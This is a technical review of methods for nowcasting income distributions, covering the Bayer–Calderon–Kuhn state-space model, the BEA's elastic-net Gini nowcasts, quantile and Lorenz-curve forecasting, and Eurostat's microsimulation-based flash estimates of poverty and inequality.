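Modelling unobserved quarterly distributions has a clearer advantage when surveys differ in timing and content. *Distributional Dynamics* (Bayer, Calderon and Kuhn, 2026) uses five surveys to estimate the joint distribution of consumption, income and wealth of US households for every quarter from 1962 to 2024. Only one of these surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, covers all three variables, and only since 1999.

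They divide each variable by its mean in the same survey and apply the inverse hyperbolic sine. They then separate the joint distribution into three quantile functions and a *copula*, which describes how households' ranks in the three variables are related. For example, it gives the share of households in both the top tenth for income and the bottom half for wealth.

Instead of splines, they use Legendre polynomials, a standard set of curves whose products with one another average zero. Because of this property, each coefficient is a simple sample average:

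ξₒ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢPₒ(uᵢ)

where xᵢ is household i's transformed income, uᵢ its rank between 0 and 1, and Pₒ the polynomial of order o. The first of them after the constant is P₁(u) = √3(2u − 1), so its coefficient equals √3 times the Gini index times the mean of transformed income. Higher orders describe finer details of the shape.

With polynomials up to order 11, the quantile functions have 36 coefficients and the copula has 1,694 that can vary. A survey that covers income and wealth but not consumption, for example, still supplies every copula coefficient that doesn't involve consumption. Principal component analysis reduces all the coefficients to eight factors, which account for 99% of their variation over the business cycle. These factors enter a state-space model together with 11 factors from a large set of macroeconomic and financial series.

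Yearly income and consumption correspond to the factors averaged over four quarters, while wealth corresponds to the factors in the quarter of the interview. Averaging the factors in effect averages quantile functions. On the original income scale, this would be exact if no household changed rank during the year, but would overstate yearly inequality if some did. Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out household-level movements.

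The method was checked by withholding data. One test uses only every fourth year of the quarterly Consumer Expenditure Survey, which cuts the number of years from 38 to 10. The estimates remain very close to those from the full data, even when the whole model is re-estimated. Another test removes one wave of the wealth survey at a time, 17 times in all, and the predictions again nearly match. The main exception is 2004, during the housing boom, when the predicted fluctuations in wealth are too large.

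The most relevant test for nowcasting drops the last four years of survey data, from 2020 to early 2024. The wealth estimates again stay close to the full-data series. But that series comes from the same model, so the test measures how much the estimates depend on the missing surveys rather than how accurate they are.

To address this problem, Bayer and colleagues simulate ten economies of 100 quarters each, draw four samples that imitate the real surveys, and compare the estimates with the known distributions. The estimated incomes of the bottom half, the next 40% and the top tenth, relative to the economy's average, have correlations of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.98 with the true values. Drawing straight lines between the observations of one survey gives correlations of only 0.72, 0.34 and 0.72.

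That survey is a weak benchmark because it covers 9,000 households every two years. The model also used a yearly survey of 60,000 households, which would have been the natural comparison for income. The artificial economy also suits the method because it responds only to economy-wide shocks, its responses are linear, and the model receives data on those shocks. The simulated surveys apparently sample the distribution of a single quarter, so the simulation would not test the aggregation problem.

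The method also removes a smooth trend from every coefficient before estimation, so its results describe fluctuations around that trend. Nowcasting this year's Gini index therefore requires adding an estimate of the trend. Trend estimates are least certain at the end of the data, where the nowcast is needed.

### How much of the distribution can macroeconomic data explain?

Macroeconomic indicators can help estimate the income distribution only to the extent that it moves with the economy. Researchers have measured this by separating unexpected changes in the distribution that come from economy-wide shocks from those that come from the distribution itself. For example, a change in wage-setting or in the kinds of jobs people hold could alter the distribution without any change in GDP.

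In *How Do Macroaggregates and Income Distribution Interact Dynamically?*, Chang, Kim and Park (2025) find that distributional shocks explain most of the variation. They use monthly incomes from the Consumer Expenditure Survey from 1980 to 2015, subtract each month's mean from that month's incomes, and summarise the resulting densities with principal components. They include these components in a VAR with industrial production, consumer prices, commodity prices and an interest rate.

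Their reason for keeping the mean separate also matters to forecasters. In their results, a rise in interest rates reduces inequality if mean income stays fixed, because fewer households are at either end of the distribution. But the rate rise also lowers the mean, and with that effect included, inequality increases. A nowcast that got the shape right but missed the change in the mean could therefore get the direction of change in the Gini index wrong.

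Bayer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the source of the changes. In their model, economy-wide shocks explain at least 70% of the variation in each of the eight factors over five years. These shocks also explain 79% to 90% of the variation in the average incomes of four household groups, and 55% to 60% of the variation in the share of households with a given combination of high or low consumption, income and wealth.

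Several differences between the studies could explain this disagreement. Bayer and colleagues include far more macroeconomic information, such as asset prices and household balance sheets, which leaves less for distributional shocks to explain. When a surprise is common to the economy and the distribution, they attribute it to the economy. They also allow for sampling error. Chang, Kim and Park treat the monthly densities as essentially exact, even though some months have only 1,825 households, so sampling noise would look like a distributional shock in their model.

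This year's GDP can be much more useful than past GDP for nowcasting the income distribution. Chang, Chen and Schorfheide find strong evidence that past macroeconomic data do not help to predict the US earnings distribution once the model includes the distribution's own past. The published version of *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* also describes the spillovers in both directions as generally small. However, surprises in the economy and in the distribution are correlated within the same quarter, so a nowcaster can use that quarter's macroeconomic data to estimate the distribution, which a forecaster can't do before the quarter happens.

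The gain from using macroeconomic data depends on the share R of the distribution's unexpected variance that they explain. Knowing them multiplies the root mean squared error by √(1 − R). If R is below one half, as it would be if distributional shocks dominated, the error falls by less than 29%. If R is 80%, it falls by 55%. These are upper limits, since they assume the forecaster knows the true coefficients. The published shares also refer to longer horizons than a nowcast.

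The British nowcasts fit the lower range better. Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.17 means that macroeconomic data reduce the squared error by about 15% and the typical error by about 8%. For the lowest fifth, the ratio of 2.15 would mean reductions of 54% and 32%, but that ratio depends on the flawed tail measure and on a specification whose predecessor showed no gain there.

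## Can inequality indices, quantiles or Lorenz curves be forecast directly?

A forecaster who needs only the Gini index, or the income share of the poorest fifth, can run a regression on the published series instead of modelling the whole distribution. This needs far fewer coefficients and avoids the errors from turning scores back into incomes, but in its simplest form it forecasts only the chosen index. Forecasting quantiles, the parameters of a standard distribution or the Lorenz curve keeps more of the distribution, though each has its own problems.

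### A regression on the national accounts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a nowcast of this kind, based on a 2024 working paper by Cornwall and Gindelsky. They predict the Gini index and the income share of each fifth in the BEA's distribution of personal income, which differs from the Census Bureau's. The BEA's distribution adjusts for household size and counts Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, as income.

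This series starts in 2000, so the nowcast for 2020 had 20 yearly observations behind it and the one for 2022 had 22. The predictors for the Gini index are the current year's wages, business owners' income, income from assets, unemployment benefits, Medicare, Medicaid and tax credits, each as a share of personal income. Cornwall and Gindelsky add an indicator for 2019, which they consider an anomaly. They estimate the coefficients β with an *elastic net*, which minimises

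Σ(yₜ − xₜ′β)² + λ₁Σ|βₖ| + λ₂Σβₖ²

The first penalty, the lasso, can set a coefficient to zero, but when two predictors are closely correlated it tends to keep one and drop the other. The second, the ridge penalty, keeps both. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalties by fitting the model to some years and testing it on the others. The equations for the five shares also include each share's values in the previous two years and the predicted Gini index.

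The accounts contain a lot of information about this particular target because the Bureau uses them to build it. It divides personal income into about 75 components, distributes each one to households with the help of survey and other records, and scales the result to the official total. Let w_c be the share of component c in personal income, and L_c(p) the part of that component that goes to the poorest share p of households, ranked by their total income. Leaving aside the adjustment for household size,

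L(p) = Σ w_c L_c(p)

G = Σ w_c C_c, where C_c = 1 − 2∫L_c(p) dp

The shares w_c are the model's predictors. If each component were always distributed across the ranks in the same way, every C_c would be constant and a linear regression on the full set of shares would give the Gini index exactly. For example, a payment of the same amount to every household has C_c = 0, so if such payments rise from nothing to 2% of personal income, the index falls by 2%, from 0.443 to 0.434. This is roughly how the pandemic payments, which the accounts record under tax credits, reduced inequality in 2020 and 2021.

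The model cannot detect changes within a component. Wages make up about half of personal income, so if C_c for wages rises by 0.01, the Gini index rises by 0.005 while every predictor stays the same. Blanchet, Saez and Zucman (2023) address this by adding current wage data to their monthly US income distributions. However, Cornwall and Gindelsky find significant errors in those estimates in turbulent years. The elastic net would probably work less well for the Census Bureau's index, because the Bureau does not scale incomes to the accounts.

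### How accurate are the Bureau's nowcasts?

The table shows the errors for 2020 to 2022 as the actual value minus the nowcast. The benchmarks, an autoregression for the Gini index and a VAR for the shares, use only the previous two years of the same series. Errors in the shares are in percentage points.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index, elastic net | +0.0006 | −0.0005 | +0.0017 |
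| Gini index, autoregression | −0.0262 | +0.0050 | +0.0080 |
| Poorest fifth, elastic net | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Second fifth, elastic net | +0.13 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| Middle fifth, elastic net | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Fourth fifth, elastic net | −0.36 | +0.26 | −0.46 |
| Richest fifth, elastic net | +0.24 | −0.20 | +0.91 |
| Richest fifth, VAR | −0.96 | +0.27 | +1.18 |

The Gini nowcasts are accurate, given that the index rose by about 0.02 in 2022. The errors in the shares are larger, and for the fourth quintile the elastic net and the VAR have the same average absolute error of 0.36 points.

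Cornwall and Gindelsky do not report a no-change forecast, but their figures are enough to compute one for 2021 and 2022. The index was 0.4206 in 2020 and 0.4221 in 2021, so a no-change forecast for 2021 would have been off by 0.0015, three times the elastic net's error but less than a third of the autoregression's. For 2022 it would have been off by about 0.021. A better benchmark would keep last year's allocation of each component and apply it to the new totals. The Bureau tried something similar with quarterly totals in 2021. According to Cornwall and Gindelsky, it worked well while the economy was growing but underestimated inequality in turbulent periods.

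The three test years favour the method because much of the change came from payments that are among the predictors. The model also benefits from hindsight. Cornwall and Gindelsky exempt tax credits from the penalties because these payments strongly affect inequality in turbulent years, which they acknowledge may not have been clear in 2020. Their success rate for predicting the direction of change, at least 90% for the Gini index, is not very informative because a prediction counts as correct whenever either the predicted or the actual change is below 0.1 points. A no-change forecast would therefore score 100%.

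The errors are larger in the shorter version of May 2025, in which Cornwall and Gindelsky use revised distributions, add a nowcast for 2023 and exempt four components from the penalties. The average absolute error of the Gini index rises from 0.0009 to about 0.002, and the 2020 error for the richest fifth rises from 0.24 to 0.6 points. The target had changed because the Bureau updated its methods in December 2024, which slightly raised measured inequality, according to slides published by the National Academies.

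Revisions to the accounts can also change the estimates. In the working paper, Cornwall and Gindelsky apply the same coefficients to the totals published in January 2023 and to those published that September, after a major revision. The estimated Gini index for 2020 falls from 0.427 to 0.422, and its change from 2020 to 2021 switches from −0.003 to +0.002, turning an estimated fall in inequality into a rise. The published distributions were revised as well, so this is not purely a nowcasting error.

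### Do the five shares add up?

Income shares must add up to 100%, and the nowcasts do, to within rounding. The elastic net's five errors sum to between −0.01 and 0.01 in each column of the table.

With ordinary least squares, the five forecast income shares automatically add up to 100 if all five equations use the same predictors, because each predictor's five coefficients then add up to zero and the five constants to 100. The total could differ from 100 if each equation used only its own past share, or if a separate lasso chose different predictors for each fifth. Cornwall and Gindelsky estimate the five equations together with the same predictors, and the software penalises the combined size of each predictor's five coefficients. This keeps the total at 100 as long as the shares are not rescaled separately before estimation.

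The five shares also set a lower limit on the Gini index, which it reaches if everyone within each fifth has the same income. For the published 2022 shares of 5.1%, 9.6%, 13.8%, 19.9% and 51.6%, this limit is 0.413, well below the published index of 0.443. Separate nowcasts of the shares and the index are therefore unlikely to be so far apart that no distribution could match both.

### The nowcast in practice

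The first estimate of a year's personal income comes out in late January, and Cornwall and Gindelsky find that it gives the same nowcasts as the totals published in March. The Bureau of Economic Analysis could therefore publish about a month after the year ends, but so far it has been slower. It announced the first nowcast, for 2024, around 8 August 2025, when the blog mesazona (2025) reposted the announcement. It published the second, for 2025, in June 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), after a delay that Equitable Growth attributes to a government shutdown.

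The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Distribution of Personal Income* gives these figures:

| | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 (nowcast) | Nominal income growth (nowcast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorest fifth | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Second fifth | 9.5% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Middle fifth | 13.4% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.0% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Richest fifth | 52.8% | 52.7% | 4.6% |

In the nowcast, no income share changes by more than 0.1 percentage points. Past nowcasts missed by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, so this one is hard to distinguish from a forecast of no change. The growth rates look more informative than they are, particularly for the poor. An error of 0.2 points in a share of 5.2% changes the estimate of the poorest fifth's income by almost 4%, about as much as its estimated growth for the year. The same error would change the estimate for the richest fifth by only 0.4%.

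### Quantiles that cross

Separate regressions can forecast the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of income. The forecasts are amounts of money, which many users prefer. Each regression can have its own predictors, so unemployment might help predict the 10th percentile and share prices the 90th.

The weakness is that quantile forecasts can cross, putting a lower percentile above a higher one. In an earlier example, the forecasts were 16,000 − 500u for the 10th percentile and 18,000 − 900u for the 12th, where u is the unemployment rate in percent. The two lines meet at u = 5, and at higher unemployment rates the forecast for the 12th percentile is below that for the 10th. Any two regression lines with different slopes cross somewhere. Crossing is most likely between neighbouring ranks, whose incomes are close together, and in unusual years, when the predictors are far from their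 averages.

The simplest repair is to sort the forecasts. At 6% unemployment they are 13,000 and 12,600, so the 10th percentile becomes 12,600 and the 12th 13,000. Sorting never increases the total squared error. Let a and b be the two forecasts, with a larger than b although it belongs to the lower rank, and let Q₁ ≤ Q₂ be the true quantiles. Then

(a − Q₁)² + (b − Q₂)² − [(b − Q₁)² + (a − Q₂)²] = 2(a − b)(Q₂ − Q₁) ≥ 0

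A longer list can be sorted by repeatedly swapping such pairs, so the result holds for any number of quantiles. If the true values are 12,500 and 13,400, sorting reduces the sum of squared errors from 890,000 to 170,000.

Another repair, *isotonic regression*, replaces quantiles that are in the wrong order with their average. Here both become 12,800, and the sum of squared errors is 450,000. Averaging does better than sorting when the true quantiles are very close together, but it implies that everyone between the 10th and 12th percentiles has the same income.

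Neither repair adds information, so if the slopes are badly estimated, the forecasts can be in the right order and still imply far too many households in a narrow range of incomes. Separate regressions also ignore how closely neighbouring percentiles move together, which may be one reason why VARs of income quantiles did worse than the functional VAR in the British comparison. Forecast quantiles never cross if the forecast raises all of last year's percentiles by the same percentage, or if it predicts the median and the logarithms of the gaps between successive quantiles, which amounts to a coarse version of the LQD.

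### Forecasting the parameters of a known distribution

If incomes always followed a lognormal distribution, a forecaster would need to predict only its two parameters, μ and σ. The forecaster would fit the distribution to each year's data, forecast the parameters, and calculate the quantiles and the Gini index from them. The forecasting model uses the logarithm of any parameter that must be positive, such as σ, so the result is always a valid distribution.

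The Singh–Maddala distribution has three parameters and fits upper tails better:

F(x) = 1 − [1 + (x/b)^a]^(−q)

Q(τ) = b[(1 − τ)^(−1/q) − 1]^(1/a)

Here b sets the scale, a controls the lower tail, and the product aq controls the upper tail, where the share of households with incomes above x falls in proportion to x^(−aq). The generalised beta distribution of the second kind adds a fourth parameter, p. Its density is proportional to x^(ap−1) / [1 + (x/b)^a]^(p+q), and it becomes the Singh–Maddala distribution when p = 1.

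More parameters improve the fit but make forecasting harder, because different combinations of values can describe nearly the same incomes. With a = 2 and q = 2, the 90th percentile is 2.28 times the median and the 10th percentile is 0.36 times the median. With a = 1.9 and q = 2.4, the ratios are 2.29 and 0.35, and the median is the same if b is 14% higher. Sampling error could easily move the estimates from one combination to the other between two years. A forecaster who combined the second q with the first a and b would put the median 10% too low, so the parameters have to be forecast jointly. The two similar distributions still differ in kurtosis, which is infinite in the first, where aq is 4, and finite in the second, where aq is 4.56.

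A fixed family also forces parts of the distribution to move together. The next table shows the shares for a lognormal with a Gini index of 0.443 (σ = 0.83), the published value for US personal income in 2022.

| | Published share | Lognormal with the same Gini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorest fifth | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Second fifth | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Middle fifth | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.9% | 22.2% |
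| Richest fifth | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Even with a perfect forecast of the Gini index, a lognormal distribution would put the richest fifth's share 2 points too low, more than twice the worst error of the elastic net. Much of this gap probably persists from year to year. A forecaster can remove the persistent part by using the lognormal only to predict the change in each share and adding that change to the last published value.

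Narayan, O'Neill and colleagues (2023), in *Non-parametric projections of national income distribution consistent with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, found that the lognormal had a similar fault in data from many countries, typically giving the top tenths too little income and the others too much. Two principal components of the income distribution by tenths fitted every tenth better, especially the highest and lowest. In their projections for five scenarios used in climate research, the Gini index drives the first component, while the second captures departures from the usual relationship between the index and the tenths. Projected inequality was consistently higher than in lognormal projections, and in some countries the ratio of the top tenth to the bottom tenth was almost three times as high. These long-term projections take the Gini index from elsewhere, so they show how to turn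 a forecast index into a distribution but not how to forecast the index.

Mixtures also relax the fixed shape. Kobayashi, Sugasawa and Kawakubo (2022), in *Spatio-temporal Smoothing, Interpolation and Prediction of Income Distributions based on Grouped Data*, model the income distribution in each of 1,741 Japanese municipalities as a weighted average of several lognormals. The survey takes place every five years and reports only how many households fall into each income bracket, and 34% of the municipalities have no published data in any of the five rounds. All municipalities share the same lognormals, but the weights differ between places and follow a random walk over time. The best forecast of a random walk is its last value, so nearly all of the predicted change comes from taxable income per taxpayer, a predictor that is available more often than the survey. The forecast will therefore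 miss changes in inequality that don't show up in taxable income.

### Lorenz curves and the logit

A forecast Lorenz curve gives the Gini index and the income share of any income group. The curve must start at 0, end at 1, rise throughout and be convex, getting steeper from left to right. Its slope at rank p is Q(p)/m, where Q(p) is the income quantile and m is mean income, so a curve that becomes flatter anywhere implies crossing quantiles.

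Shang forecast Lorenz curves for the 20 regions of Italy. The Bank of Italy's survey covers around 8,000 households, and between 1998 and 2020 it provided 11 curves per region. Shang transforms each curve with the logit,

Y(p) = ln[L(p) / (1 − L(p))]

then applies FPCA and forecasts the scores with ordinary time-series models. One version treats each region separately. Another, the functional median polish, first splits each curve into a part common to all regions, a fixed part for the region and a remainder, and forecasts only the remainder. Shang also tested two factor models from other researchers, which extract movements shared by many regions. The first forecast used the six surveys up to 2008, and the remaining five served as the test.

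| Method | Average divergence × 100 | Regions where it was best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each region separately | 0.106 | 5 |
| Functional median polish | 0.105 | 6 |
| Factor model of Gao and co-authors | 0.095 | 7 |
| Factor model of Tavakoli and co-authors | 0.144 | 1 |

(The first two methods tied in Sardinia.) The model of Gao and co-authors has the lowest average but beats the separate forecasts in only 9 of the 20 regions. Sicily alone accounts for about two-fifths of its advantage. The ranking could easily change, because there are only five test surveys and the first three methods differ little.

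The measure is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the heights of the curves. A value of 0.1 corresponds to errors of about 2 percentage points in a typical cumulative share. Errors of that size change the Gini index by nearly 0.04 if they all have the same sign, but much of this may be survey noise, because an average region has only about 400 households in the sample. The Gini's standard error is 0.002 in the US survey of 90,000 addresses, which scales to about 0.03 for a sample of 400. Shang did not compare the four methods with a no-change forecast, which would have shown whether any of them had predicted real changes.

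The forecast intervals were much too narrow. Shang reports an average gap between stated and actual coverage of 25 to 34 percentage points for 95% intervals, across the three methods that produced them. Coverage can exceed 95% by at most 5 points, so nearly all of this gap must come from intervals that missed the observed curve too often. On average, they contained it roughly 60% to 70% of the time. The intervals rely on resampling a very small number of past errors.

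Converting back from the logit keeps the curve between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it rise or keep it convex. Differentiating L twice gives

L′ = L(1 − L)Y′

L″ = L(1 − L)[Y″ + (1 − 2L)(Y′)²]

The curve rises only if Y does, and it is convex only if the expression in square brackets is never negative. A forecast built from principal components can violate both conditions. Shang uses isotonic regression to make the curve rise but does not constrain it to be convex.

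The US income shares for 2022 show why this is not enough. The poorest 20%, 40% and 60% received 5.1%, 14.7% and 28.5% of income. If a forecast gets the first and third figures right but puts the logit of the middle one 0.2 too high, the middle figure becomes 17.4%. The curve still rises, so isotonic regression leaves it unchanged, but the second fifth now receives 12.3% of income and the middle fifth only 11.1%. This is impossible, because every household in the middle fifth has at least as much income as any in the second. Sorting the shares of the five fifths, or applying isotonic regression to them instead of to the cumulative shares, would solve the problem.

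### Building the constraints in

Bongiorno and Goia (2019), in *Describing the concentration of income populations by functional principal component analysis*, show with a simple example when untransformed Lorenz curves cause trouble. They take curves of the form

L(p) = Upᵃ + (1 − U)pᵇ

where U lies between 0 and 1, and all values in that range are equally likely. One principal component describes these curves exactly. Moving along it from the average gives a valid curve up to √3 standard deviations, which is also where the observed curves end. A forecast that stays within past experience is therefore safe in this example, but one that extrapolates a trend beyond it isn't.

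Their solution is to work with the logarithm of the second derivative. Since L′(p) = Q(p)/m,

L″(p) = Q′(p)/m

log L″(p) = q(p) − log m

The transformed curve is thus the LQD with a constant removed and its sign reversed. Applying FPCA to it and integrating twice always gives a convex curve. But the integration needs a starting slope, which Bongiorno and Goia's inverse formula sets to zero, assuming the poorest household has no income. The starting slope corresponds to the missing location that a forecaster using the LQD also has to supply.

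Hiraki, Hamura and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Modeling of Shape-constrained Functional Time Series*, avoid derivatives altogether. They write each month's curve as a weighted average of a few fixed Lorenz curves:

Lₜ(p) = Σ πₜₖ hₖ(p), with πₜₖ ≥ 0 and Σ πₜₖ = 1

The model takes a weighted average of fixed curves that are rising and convex, so the result is also rising and convex. A softmax function turns unrestricted numbers, each following its own autoregression, into positive weights that add up to 1. The Gini index of the resulting curve is the same weighted average of the fixed curves' Gini indices. Hiraki and colleagues applied the model to the income shares of about 10,000 Japanese working households in each of the 225 months from January 2000 to September 2018. The data give only four points on each curve, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

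They compared it with an unconstrained model in which the four heights follow random walks. Joining the observed points with straight lines gives the theoretical minimum for the Gini index. The unconstrained model's estimates were below this minimum, while the constrained model's always lay between the minimum and the maximum. This is weaker evidence for the constraints than it seems, because Hiraki and colleagues also used straight lines to calculate the unconstrained model's index, as that model has no curve between the four points. Straight lines give the lowest possible index for any set of heights. For a lognormal with σ = 0.8, they give 0.398 instead of 0.428 even if all four heights are exactly right. If smoothing then makes the estimated heights slightly higher than the observed ones, the index falls below the minimum. Using a smooth convex curve through the same four estimates would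 have made the comparison fairer.

The constrained model also has a limit, because its Gini index must lie within the range of the fixed curves' indices. The curves used for the Japanese data are all beta distribution functions, which are convex if a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 1 and have a Gini index of (a − b)/(a + b). One set of five curves allows any index from 0 to 0.54, but another set of three allows only 0.14 to 0.30, so a forecast based on it could not follow a rise in the index above 0.30. Hiraki and colleagues found nearly identical Gini estimates with both sets, but they estimated inequality in months with data and did not test any forecasts.

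## How do statistical offices estimate the current distribution from old survey records?

A regression relies on past relationships, so it is less reliable when a government introduces a new benefit or closes much of the economy. *Microsimulation* takes household records from an old survey, adjusts each one to current conditions, and applies this year's tax and benefit rules. Eurostat also tried macroeconomic models and questions about current income, but its recent estimates come mainly from microsimulation, according to its *Flash estimates of income inequalities and poverty indicators for 2025 (FE 2025)* (2026). Accuracy was one reason for this choice. Another was that users and national statistical offices prefer microsimulation because it allows detailed analysis and shows the link with policy changes, according to *Flash estimates of income inequalities and poverty indicators for 2019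 (FE 2019)* (2020).

### One household, step by step

This example uses an invented household and invented tax and benefit rules. The household has two adults, Anna and Ben, and a ten-year-old child. The survey recorded their incomes in 2023, and the statistical office wants to estimate the income distribution in 2025.

1. Read the old record. Anna earned 30,000 and Ben 18,000, and the household received 2,000 in child benefit. Each adult paid 20% tax on income above 10,000.
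2. Update jobs. Labour statistics show that employment has fallen among workers like Ben, and the model selects him as one of those who lose their jobs. It gives him five months of work in 2025, which cuts his earnings to 7,500.
3. Raise incomes. Wages grew by 8% over the two years, so Anna's earnings become 32,400 and Ben's 8,100.
4. Apply the 2025 rules. Ben qualifies for 60% of his former wage for seven months. Child benefit is now 2,400, and tax starts at 11,000.
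5. Add up disposable income.

| | 2023 record | 2025 if Ben keeps his job | 2025 if he loses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's earnings | 30,000 | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| Ben's earnings | 18,000 | 19,440 | 8,100 |
| Unemployment benefit | 0 | 0 | 6,804 |
| Child benefit | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Tax | −5,600 | −5,968 | −5,061 |
| Disposable income | 44,400 | 48,272 | 44,643 |

When Ben loses his job, his earnings fall by 11,340, but the household's disposable income falls by only 3,629, because the benefit and lower taxes offset about two-thirds of the loss.

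The office then adjusts for household size. Eurostat counts the first adult as 1, every other member aged 14 or over as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3. This household counts as 1.8 adults, so the office divides its income by 1.8 and assigns the result, 24,802, to each of its three members. If the household represents 1,500 similar ones, that figure applies to 4,500 people. After doing the same for every record, the office sorts people by adjusted income and calculates the median, the poverty rate or any other feature directly.

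For step 4, Eurostat uses EUROMOD, a model of every EU country's tax and benefit rules. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, maintains it with national teams. EUROMOD calculates direct taxes, social insurance contributions and most cash benefits. It cannot calculate most pensions, which depend on decades of contributions, or disability benefits, which depend on health. For these, it starts from the recorded amount and raises it in line with official indexation rules or average benefit levels.

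The indices in step 3 affect relative incomes as well as average ones. If pensions rise by 3% and the median income by 5%, a pensioner with an income of 61% of the median falls to 59.8%, below the usual poverty line of 60%. For 2025, Eurostat found that poverty among older people tended to rise where pensions grew more slowly than wages, such as in Czechia, Finland and Hungary. It also found that poverty among older people fell significantly in Denmark, Estonia and Latvia, where pensions grew faster. In some countries many pensioners have incomes close to the poverty line, so a small error in either index can noticeably change the estimated poverty rate.

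In most countries, Eurostat updates the wages in old survey records with a separate labour cost index for each sector. Everyone in a sector gets the same percentage rise, so the estimates don't capture growing pay gaps within a sector. This may be one reason why Eurostat's estimates for 2023 show income growing at almost the same rate in every fifth of the EU population, between 6.0% and 6.3%. The BEA's regression has a similar weakness, because it assumes that each kind of income keeps its old distribution.

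### Choosing who loses a job

Step 2 requires the most guesswork. Eurostat takes the number of job changes from the EU Labour Force Survey, whose results appear well before those of the income survey. If employment in a group falls by 10,000, the model must move enough survey respondents from work to unemployment to represent 10,000 people.

To decide whose employment status to change in the income survey, Eurostat looks at people whom the labour survey interviewed in consecutive quarters. It estimates how the chance of losing or finding a job depends on characteristics such as age, sex, education, region, sector, occupation and type of contract. It then calculates this chance for everyone in the income survey and selects people, starting with those with the highest chance, until it reaches the target.

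Selecting the workers with the highest risk of losing their jobs overstates how concentrated job losses are. Suppose 100 workers each have a 10% risk and 900 each have a 2% risk. On average, 28 will lose their jobs, 10 from the first group and 18 from the second. A model that selects the 28 workers at highest risk takes them all from the first group. If those workers are also the worst paid, the model exaggerates the rise in poverty. Eurostat therefore sets separate targets by sex, age, type of contract, sector, and whether people are employees or self-employed, as far as each country's sample size allows. In a second round, it fills any remaining gap by sex and age alone. Separate targets spread job losses more widely, but the model still overstates how concentrated they are within each group.

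The targets are net changes. If 50,000 people in a group lose their jobs and 60,000 others find one, the model moves only 10,000 into work. This is reasonable when turnover is stable, because the old records already include people who worked for only part of the year. But if turnover rose while employment stayed the same, the model would miss the change.

Eurostat's list of characteristics also leaves out whether a person's partner has lost a job. Partners who work in the same industry may well lose their jobs at the same time. A model that treats each partner separately would produce too few households with no earnings.

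The old survey has no wage for people who move into work. Eurostat uses a regression to predict everyone's pay, then gives each new worker the actual pay of someone with a similar prediction. Giving new workers their predicted pay instead would make their earnings too similar. The model then multiplies this monthly wage by a number of months worked, which it draws from the labour survey.

### Reweighting

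The alternative is to leave the records unchanged and adjust their weights, meaning the number of people each one represents. Suppose a survey has 19 workers and one unemployed person, each representing 1,000 people, and unemployment doubles from 5% to 10%. The unemployed person now represents 2,000 people and each worker about 947. With several targets, such as age, education and employment, a computer searches for weights that meet all of them while staying close to the original ones.

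Reweighting is simple and adds no invented incomes. It can also adjust for an ageing population, whereas simulating job changes updates only the labour market. But in a review of Belgian estimates in *BE-FAST Deliverable 2.1*, Janssens and Marchal point out that reweighting treats the newly unemployed like people who were already unemployed. If the one unemployed person in the example has been out of work for years and lives on 9,000 of social assistance, reweighting doubles the number of people with that income, even though Ben, in his first year of unemployment, has almost 15,000 in wages and benefits before tax.

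*The Transformation of Public Policy Analysis in Times of Crisis* (O'Donoghue and Sologon, 2023) adds that each extra target divides the sample into smaller groups, so a few unusual households can end up representing many people. Eurostat used reweighting for Belgium until its 2019 estimates, then switched to simulating job changes when the pandemic began. It now prefers this method whenever the labour market changes sharply, and used it for 2025.

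### Eurostat's flash estimates

The flash estimates for 2025 start from survey records with 2023 incomes. Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate in the EU remains broadly stable* (2026) came out on 26 May 2026, less than five months after 2025 ended. The usual delay is about six months, and most of Eurostat's estimates for 2019 did not come out until September and October 2020. The flash estimates now come out roughly a year before the survey results they predict.

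Eurostat publishes poverty rates (overall, by age and for people in work), the ratio of the richest fifth's income share to the poorest fifth's, and the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of income. The list in its 2020 report does not include the Gini index, so these estimates can't be compared directly with most of the statistical nowcasts.

Eurostat calculates its flash estimate by simulating the change from one year to the next and adding it to the last survey figure. For example, if the model gives a poverty rate of 15.8% for 2024 and 15.9% for 2025, and the survey figure for 2024 was 16.3%, the flash estimate for 2025 is 16.4%. Any error that affects both simulated years equally cancels out. However, the estimate still includes the last survey's sampling error, as a no-change forecast does.

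Eurostat runs several checks before publishing its estimates. In one, it simulates past years and compares the predicted changes with those in the survey. For the 2019 estimates, it tested 2012 to 2018 and gave recent years more weight because both the data and the model had improved. The allowed error depends on the survey's precision, so estimates for a country with a noisier survey can pass with larger errors.

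Eurostat also compares the growth in total income in its flash estimates with the growth in the national accounts. For 2019 the two growth rates differed by at most 0.8 percentage points in 10 of 13 countries. The flash estimate was 1.2 points below the national accounts in Finland, 2.4 points above in Slovakia and 2.5 points above in Spain. This comparison can reveal a bad wage index, but not whether the model assigned the income to the right households.

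National statistical offices then comment on the results, and Eurostat withholds estimates it considers unreliable. It calculates the EU figure only if the available countries cover at least 80% of the EU population. If the published national estimates cover less than that, it marks the EU figure as having low reliability.

### What the published intervals leave out

Eurostat gives national estimates as ranges. It starts with an interval around the estimated change and rounds it outwards to the nearest half or whole percentage point. For example, if the poverty rate is estimated to have fallen by 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.9 to −0.1, the published range is −1 to 0. For large changes, the range is open-ended, such as "more than 2 points".

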